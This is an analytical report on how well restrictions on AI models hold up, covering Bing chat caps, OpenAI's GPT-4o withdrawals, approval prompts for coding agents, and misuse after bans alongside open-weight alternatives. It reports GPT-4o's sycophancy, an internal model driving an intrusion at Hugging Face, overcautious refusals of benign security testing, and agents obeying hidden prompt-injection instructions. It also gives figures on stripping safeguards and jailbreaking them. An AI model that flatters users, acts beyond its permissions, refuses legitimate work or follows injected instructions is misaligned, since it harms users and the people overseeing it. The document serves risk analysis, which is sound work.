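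Users complained almost at once. Many said the chatbot's oddities had made it interesting, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. Others told Microsoft they needed longer chats to search effectively, and in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* the company cited this feedback as background to its first increase. That increase, to 6 turns per session and 60 a day, came four days after the caps. The daily cap was 100 by February 24, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). In March the limits reached 10 turns per session and 120 a day (Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*), and Okemwa (2023), in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, reported caps of 30 and 300 on June 1.

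Microsoft itself gave users a way around the limit. After 5 turns, they could click an icon and start a new conversation with the same model, up to ten times a day. Leakage, measured as continued use of the model, was probably very high. But Microsoft wanted to keep the model out of the long conversations in which it misbehaved, not to stop people using it, and every fresh start cleared the earlier messages that had confused it. A limit aimed at the conditions that trigger a fault can work even if people keep using the model a lot, as long as the developer has identified those conditions correctly.

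Microsoft first capped chats at a third of the length at which it had seen trouble. By June it had raised the cap to twice the length at which the trouble had appeared. The company said it was improving the model, so it may have raised the cap because the model behaved better. It may also have been responding to impatient users and competition with Google. Microsoft didn't publish how often the model gave hostile replies under any of these limits, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

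The company also brought the chatbot to smartphones on February 22, five days after imposing the caps. If the caps halved bad replies per user while the phone apps doubled the number of users, the total number of bad replies would not have changed. A developer that restricts a model to release it more widely needs to count harm across all users, not just per conversation.

### The three withdrawals of GPT-4o

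OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT three times in less than ten months. It gave the model's misbehaviour as the reason only the first time.

| Date | What OpenAI withdrew | Reason it gave | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 28, 2025 | An update to GPT-4o, released days earlier | The update flattered users and reinforced negative emotions | The previous version of GPT-4o |
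| August 7, 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, for most users | GPT-5 was a more advanced model | GPT-4o through the API |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Newer models had improved, and only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day | Some versions of GPT-4o through the API |

#### The sycophancy rollback

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI finished releasing its April update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version for everyone on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

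OpenAI had missed the problem partly because people liked the model. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tends to favour agreeable answers. The small group of users who tried the update before launch also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

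This was the simplest withdrawal of the three. OpenAI held the only copy of the faulty version, and ChatGPT users could go back to the version they had been using the week before. They had also had only a few days to get used to the update. The same ratings suggest that many people would have wanted to keep the update if OpenAI had noticed the fault after a year.

#### Removal and return in August 2025

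When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI presented this as an upgrade, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o among GPT-5's improvements. The removal would therefore have reduced exposure to a known fault, although OpenAI didn't give that as the reason.

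The removal of GPT-4o lasted about a day. On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Plus subscribers could choose the model again (statement reproduced by Willison, 2025). The following week, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as a default for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal (VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). He also admitted that the company had underestimated how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

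*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Relatively few described moving to another service. Lai attributes this to many users seeing their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. One wrote that without it, "he's not Rui". People who believe this can't take the relationship elsewhere, so they put pressure on the company instead.

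Wu found something similar in a much larger collection of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Only 2.3% of the posts with usable text were mainly about alternatives. In 42% of the posts containing a demand, the poster wanted OpenAI to keep or restore access.

Neither study measures displacement. Someone who had happily switched to Google's Gemini had little reason to post #keep4o, so the posts overrepresent people who stayed to protest. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts. In Wu's study, an AI model sorted the posts, and the checks on its accuracy are incomplete. The percentages are good enough to show what protesters asked for, but not what most GPT-4o users did.

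#### When the developer gives in

A restriction can also fail because the developer lifts it, which leakage doesn't capture. In August 2025, users who wanted GPT-4o back had only to wait a day for OpenAI to restore and support it.

This kind of failure is a particular danger when people enjoy the fault. Users of a flattering or affectionate model can petition for its return and expect more sympathy than attackers who want a hacking tool back, and the most attached users have the most reason to join in. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its removal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) considers the possibility that such models stay in service longer than is technically sensible.

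Some complaints were reasonable despite users' attachment to GPT-4o, because some people had built their work around the model and lost it without notice. In Lai's data, posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), so part of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change. A developer can reduce that anger by giving notice or a transition period, unless the fault is too dangerous to leave in place.

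#### Rerouting and retirement

In September 2025 OpenAI tried a narrower limit. Users could still select GPT-4o, but the system could switch to another model partway through a conversation that turned to sensitive or emotional topics. The limit was aimed fairly precisely at the conversations in which emotional reliance would do most harm. It was unpopular, and about 21% of the posts with demands in Wu's collection contained objections to rerouting or to other changes in how the model behaved.

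OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It said it had brought the model back in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It also said that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025 is half a million people. GPT-4o's share was higher among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Rerouting may also have driven some of them away before the count.

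Protest on X was even heavier in February 2026 than in August, but OpenAI didn't reverse the decision. It had given notice this time and had replacements with some of the same qualities. It's hard to know which of these mattered, or whether OpenAI had decided it could do without the remaining users.

#### Access through the API and imitations

GPT-4o stayed available in the API throughout. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (August 2025) suggested that a small but determined group might rush to other companies' chat apps that used the model. No one seems to have counted how many did.

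By 2026 this workaround had become less satisfying. On February 17, four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, as it had announced the previous November. Fans preferred that version to the GPT-4o models that remained in the API, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026). Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3 (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

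Moving to the API could be worse for a vulnerable user than staying in the app. The *LLM Spirals of Delusion* audit found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API. If real conversations followed that pattern, h_w for these users would be about 2, and a ban that moved more than half of them to the API would do net harm.

OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before removing a generally available model from the API, but it can act faster for safety reasons. It followed the ordinary timetable for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the oldest fixed version, more than eight months after the model left ChatGPT. That gap makes sense for retiring a product that few people use, but it would have been very long if the aim had been to end exposure to a dangerous fault.

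Some people looked for a substitute instead. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* (2026) described users searching for somewhere to recreate their companions before the February deadline. Lai cites an earlier study by Jaime Banks, which found that some users of the companion app Soulmate tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service after the app shut down. Such an imitation is displacement by the definition used here, but it may reproduce the fault along with the personality. A user who instructs a new model to be as affectionate and agreeable as GPT-4o is asking for much of what OpenAI was trying to reduce. It is unknown how many such imitations exist or how many of their users are worse off.

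### Limits on what agents do alone

An approval step makes an agent propose an action, such as running a command, and wait for the user to allow it. The step is meant to catch the agent's mistakes before they do damage, but unlike a cap on chat length, it only works if the user pays attention.

Claude Code originally asked for approval of every command and file change by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that as users gained experience, they increasingly let the agent work without any manual approval. Anthropic interprets this as steadily growing trust, though it allows that some users were just setting up the product the way they liked. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Many had moved from checking each step to watching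 the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

Newer figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) show that little of the original limit remained by the summer.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approved | 97% |
| Users who had ever switched off prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users with saved rules that allow practically any command | about 48% |
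| Interactive sessions that started with prompts switched off | 25% |

Shell commands are text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, including deleting files. The 62% includes anyone who had switched off the prompts even once, so the 25% is a better guide to everyday use. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so a 97% approval rate isn't alarming in itself.

To find out whether people still read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through the session, it replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

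Together these numbers suggest that approval prompts can fail almost as completely when users click "approve" as when they switch the prompts off. Suppose agents propose 100 dangerous commands, spread evenly over all sessions. If 25 arise where prompts are off, and users catch 13.6% of the other 75, the approval step stops about 10. About 90 commands then get through, and fewer than a third of those come from people who had visibly removed the limit. A developer that counted only those people would think its restriction was working in three-quarters of sessions.

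The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so programmers with a real database at risk might do better. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a poor result for manual approval, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. It made the check the default on most of its personal and team plans from August 14, and reported that the check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

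Users gave more thought to larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Asking for approval less often, and about larger decisions, might therefore lose less protection than asking at every step.

#### Agents built through the API

The approval step is part of the app, not the model. A programmer who calls the model through the API receives its proposed action as text, writes the software that carries it out, and chooses whether that software asks a person first. Someone who dislikes the approval prompts in one coding app can therefore build an agent without them or use another company's product that leaves them out.

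This is a gap between interfaces, like the gaps that let people keep using Grok's image editor, but it is harder for the developer to close. Businesses buy API access to build their own automation, and many of their agents run overnight with nobody there to approve actions. The developer can see what the model proposes but may not know whether a person checked it. It could limit the model itself, for example by training it to decline certain irreversible actions, but this would also restrict customers who have good safeguards.

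There is no public count of people who build or choose such agents because of an app's approval prompts. The figures for Claude Code don't include them, since a user who leaves the app no longer appears in its data on settings or approval rates.

#### Switching to another company's agent

Users can also avoid the prompts by switching to a rival's coding agent. Whether this is safer depends on the fault. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test one weakness, agents obeying malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents they read. With the automated check on, three Claude models each faced 720 attacks, and none succeeded. With all the permission checks off, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed the hidden instructions in 5.83% of attempts with its own automated review on, and in 19.03% without it.

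On these figures, a Claude user who switches off the prompts is at less risk from hidden instructions than one who leaves for Codex and keeps its review on. The workaround therefore does less harm than displacement, the reverse of the usual order. However, Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI updated its review system shortly afterwards. The test also covered only one weakness and didn't measure, for example, whether Codex deletes the wrong files less often.

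### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer that considers a model unsafe to release can restrict it to its own staff. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this with future frontier models. Many no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

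Limiting a model to internal use protects against misuse about as well as a partial restriction can. Outsiders have no prompt, account or API to reach it through, so they would have to steal the model or get help from an employee. The restriction protects much less against misalignment. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

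Anthropic's point is strong because a company's researchers are users too. They may give the model harder tasks, more computing power and access to more sensitive systems than any customer would. The intrusion at Hugging Face, driven mainly by an internal OpenAI model, shows that the harm can also reach outsiders, and a ban on public release would not have prevented that intrusion.

Suppose staff account for 2% of a model's uses, but a failure during staff use does 20 times as much damage as one during outside use. Keeping the model internal would then remove 98 of 138 units of expected harm, or 71%. If a failure during staff use did 200 times as much damage, the restriction would remove only 20%. Companies don't publish the figures needed to tell which example is more realistic.

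Restricting a model to internal use also reduces the number of people who might notice a fault. OpenAI missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o during testing and recognised it within two days of a full public release, partly from users' feedback. This does not justify releasing a dangerous model to find its faults, but a developer that keeps one internal needs another way to find them, such as giving outside testers access. Otherwise, the public learns about internal failures only when the company discloses them or when the damage happens on somebody else's computers, as it did at Hugging Face.

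## Malicious users and the open-weight models open to them

When a developer refuses a harmful request or bans the user who made it, that user can try the same model again, switch to another, or give up. Most of what outsiders know about this choice comes from developers' threat reports, which describe misuse that a company found and stopped. These reports cover what attackers did before a ban in much more detail than what they did afterwards.

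### What attackers did next

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One supplied pro-Russian stories to a radio station in the Central African Republic. Its operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the securityforces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to citing anonymous sources. The operation continued, but this workaround was probably much less harmful than the original request, which was the one most likely to get somebody killed.

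Other operators hid their identities. People running influence campaigns reached Claude through VPNs, foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and third-party services that masked their internet addresses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier disruption. In the same period, OpenAI found a Russian-speaking operator using several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware.

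Stolen API keys are a bigger problem for bans. A key is the credential that lets a customer's software call a model, and whoever holds it looks like the customer. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who used only stolen keys to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month, rotating the keys so that the traffic blended in with their owners'. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When a developer cancels a stolen key, the attacker moves to the next one, while the customer has to repair its software.

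Some attackers already use several companies' models. The returning Russian operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models, and the hacktivist's software agents vetted findings from different models. OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. This makes displacement easier, because someone with three accounts who loses one doesn't need to search for a substitute, but it isn't itself displacement, since nobody had to refuse them first.

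The closest thing to a documented failure involves a Russian-speaking criminal group that wanted a Claude model Anthropic hadn't released. The group tried more than a dozen approaches and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed, but the restriction didn't stop the group's crimes. It had stolen keys to several providers' existing models and used them for further intrusions.

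Malicious use of open-weight models is harder to document, but there is one clear example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These criminals evidently found open-weight models good enough, but it is unknown how many of them first tried a hosted service that refused.

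In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that adversaries had moved from early experiments with generative models to using them at industrial scale. Bans haven't stopped overall misuse from growing, though nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without them.

#### No cases on the most restricted models

None of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models, except for one attempt at illicit distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic says the stronger models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks.

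That is encouraging, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of the nine-month period. Attackers may also have avoided it because they knew about the classifiers, or used it without Anthropic noticing. Many of them didn't need it, and limiting the best model doesn't prevent damage that the next-best models can already do. In one intrusion by ShinyHunters affiliates, a single stolen developer token led to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

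### The people a provider can't see

These reports include only attackers who used the company's model, were caught, and left enough evidence to be worth writing about. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose this subset of such bans because it had enough detail about them.

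The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, highlights the finding that 67.3% of the 832 accounts used AI to write malware. It also warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. The 67.3% therefore applies only to well-documented bans, and the figure for all attackers could be quite different.

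Some malicious users are caught because they are careless. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed the group's security precautions. The group would have been harder to find if it had not used ChatGPT for its paperwork.

The same problem makes it impossible to calculate leakage from bans. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 malicious users and later recognises 150 of them on new accounts. At least 15% came back, but the other 850 could have done anything:

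| | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Came back and the developer noticed | 150 | 150 |
| Came back unnoticed | 150 | 200 |
| Moved to another model | 300 | 600 |
| Gave up | 400 | 50 |
| Leakage | 60% | 95% |

The developer would have the same records in both columns. The people it recognises are also likely to be the less skilled ones, so it could easily conclude that most banned users are amateurs.

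Companies can narrow this gap by sharing what they know, as Anthropic does with authorities and industry partners. Sharing works only while the user is on some company's service. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can no longer see how a model is used once it releases the weights. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, helped write the framework, so it agrees with its critics on this point.

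For people who leave for a private model, then, the only thing anyone can measure is what the model would offer them.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time, by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* did this in October 2026 with a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks.

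Other estimates cover general ability. Epoch AI has its own index, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used one from the company Artificial Analysis. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with secret ones.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
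| Barry | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models on general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, on general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one, on general ability | 177 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

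The estimates differ partly because a model can be good at general tasks and less good at hacking. Barry and Raschka also looked at different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, after Barry's estimate, so the hacking lag may have shrunk since October.

The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so an estimate made just after such a release will be much smaller than one made just before it.

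Open-weight models lag the frontier by about half as long on benchmarks with public questions as on those with private questions. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. The gap also widens on longer tasks. AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, though it considers the second comparison weaker evidence.

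Finally, Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use. A laboratory may have had the same capability months earlier and kept it to itself or shared it only with selected partners. How long a restriction keeps a capability from attackers should be measured from when the restricted model was ready, which makes the lag longer than Raschka's figure.

#### What happened after Mythos Preview

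A recent case gives some idea of how much a lag helps in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits by itself. The company gave the model to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it publicly. In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is also good at building complete exploits.

The defenders therefore had roughly four months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in that programme. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and designed the restricted release, so they have two reasons to present it as a success. They also don't claim that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview. If it is weaker, the restriction was still withholding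 some capability after August.

Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested what GLM-5.3 could do with security fixes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published but not yet shipped. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. A defender who finds a flaw during the head start but fixes it slowly could leave users more exposed than before, because an attacker with an open-weight model can use the published fix to locate the flaw.

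### How much time a restriction buys, and from whom

Suppose a developer launches a model with new hacking abilities and blocks those abilities from the first day. An open-weight model catches up 6.5 months later, the middle of Barry's range. Different people then wait different lengths of time.

| Who wants the ability | What they need besides the weights | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| State agency or large criminal group | Its own servers and engineers, already in place | 6.5 months |
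| Criminal with some money | A company that hosts the model and asks few questions | about 7 months |
| Lone attacker who wants to run it at home | A much smaller model that performs as well | up to 12 months |
| Casual user | Enough interest to look for it | possibly forever |

The 12 months come from a 2025 finding, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. The finding covers general performance, and the wait for hacking ability could be longer. The extra two weeks in the second row are invented.

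If the developer imposes the block three months after launch, the first three waits shrink to 3.5, 4 and 9 months, and everyone has already had access to the model for three months. A state agency that steals an approved partner's login doesn't have to wait.

Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and altering them takes a lot of hardware and expertise. That is true of people who run the models themselves, but others can cheaply rent access from a hosting company. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices are too low to deter attackers, but the hosting company might stop them if it checks its customers and monitors their traffic.

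An attacker's skill matters more than their hardware. In AISI's 32-step attack, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. An expert could take over from there, but an amateur probably couldn't and would have to wait for a model that can finish the attack. AISI's simulated network also had no active defenders, so real targets should be harder, especially for amateurs.

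The restriction still limits malicious users after half a year. They get the ability that the closed model had six months earlier, but the newest closed models are more capable by then. If developers restrict each new generation and the lag stays the same, attackers stay half a year behind, though they still become more dangerous in absolute terms. The lag may change, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

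### Safeguards on open-weight models

In 2026, the safety non-profit SaferAI tested how often models refuse dangerous requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

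GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 differed about as much as they could in SaferAI's test, but the test measures willingness to help and is weak evidence about harm. SaferAI's testers had no bad intentions and Opus 4.7 still refused them, so the result that makes GLM-5.2 look reckless also makes Opus 4.7 look like a poor tool for a security team.

Other testers also met little resistance from open-weight models. AISI reported that safeguards barely impeded its work. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mostly on reverse engineering, but complied after a few more attempts. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Since Anthropic chose the attacks, its own safeguards may have been unusually well suited to stopping them.

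Open-weight models don't have to be this permissive at release. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi did best. About a third of all answers helped with an attack more than an ordinary search would. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. Each request was tried only once, so persistent users would presumably have got more help.

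Two models in that sample were altered versions, from which somebody had removed the safeguards. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

#### Removing the safeguards

AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes removing a downloaded model's safeguards as quick and cheap. But the altered model can lose some of its ability or behave oddly, and the outcome is less certain for the largest models. An attacker who needs a very capable model may therefore get a somewhat worse one than the benchmarks suggest.

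Most people who want an altered model don't have to make it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Many of these are public, so one capable person can supply everyone who finds the download. The skill needed to remove safeguards is therefore a weak barrier after the first few weeks of a model's release, although the skill needed to use the altered model may still be a strong one.

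A developer could instead filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. AISI and two partners found this more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues cite another test, on OpenAI's open-weight model, in which filtering didn't work. Filtering seems most promising for biology, where a developer can remove a whole area of knowledge. It is harder for hacking, because a model must recognise exploits to help defend against them.

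### Amateurs stopped or defenders burdened

This evidence supports two views of restrictions on closed models. One is that they still stop the casual and unskilled people who make up most would-be attackers. The other is that serious attackers can use other models, so the restrictions mostly hinder defenders.

The evidence for the first view is largely indirect. AISI considers even removable filters useful against unsophisticated users, who won't bother to switch them off. Criminals also go to some trouble to get access to Claude. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen access, and a group that sold "cheap Claude" while secretly routing customers to another model and stealing their credentials. If open-weight models were as good and as easy to use, fewer people would want stolen access. But some of the demand exists because a stolen key lets an attacker charge their usage to someone else.

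However, AI has made the distinction between amateurs and professionals less useful. The French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, built a search engine holding tens of millions of rows of leaked personal data. Restrictions stop people with little motivation, who might not have done much damage anyway.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues for something close to the second view, that it is no longer possible to restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning people. This was premature when Uren wrote it in June. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which AISI rated equal to closed models from before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 made the argument much stronger two months later.

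Restrictions do hinder defenders, as SaferAI's unfinished benchmark and the refusals Hugging Face met during its own emergency show. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks open models favour defence, because a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, which lack Hugging Face's skill and hardware.

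The two views can both be correct at different times. In a hypothetical example, a block stops 100 casual uses a month that would each do one unit of harm, and 20 skilled uses that would each do ten. It prevents 300 units of harm, but defenders lose 140 units of benefit, so the net gain is 160. Then an equally good open-weight model comes out and all the skilled attackers move to it. The block now prevents only 100 units of harm while defenders still lose 140, so it does more harm than good. But defenders can download the model too. If that reduces their loss to 40 units, the block has a net gain of 60 and is worth keeping.

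Once an open-weight model catches up with a restricted one, most attackers will find it. Whether the restriction is still worthwhile may then depend less on them than on whether ordinary defenders can also use the open model. Large security companies can, but a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software would probably benefit more from access to the restricted model through a vetted programme than from the open model's weights.
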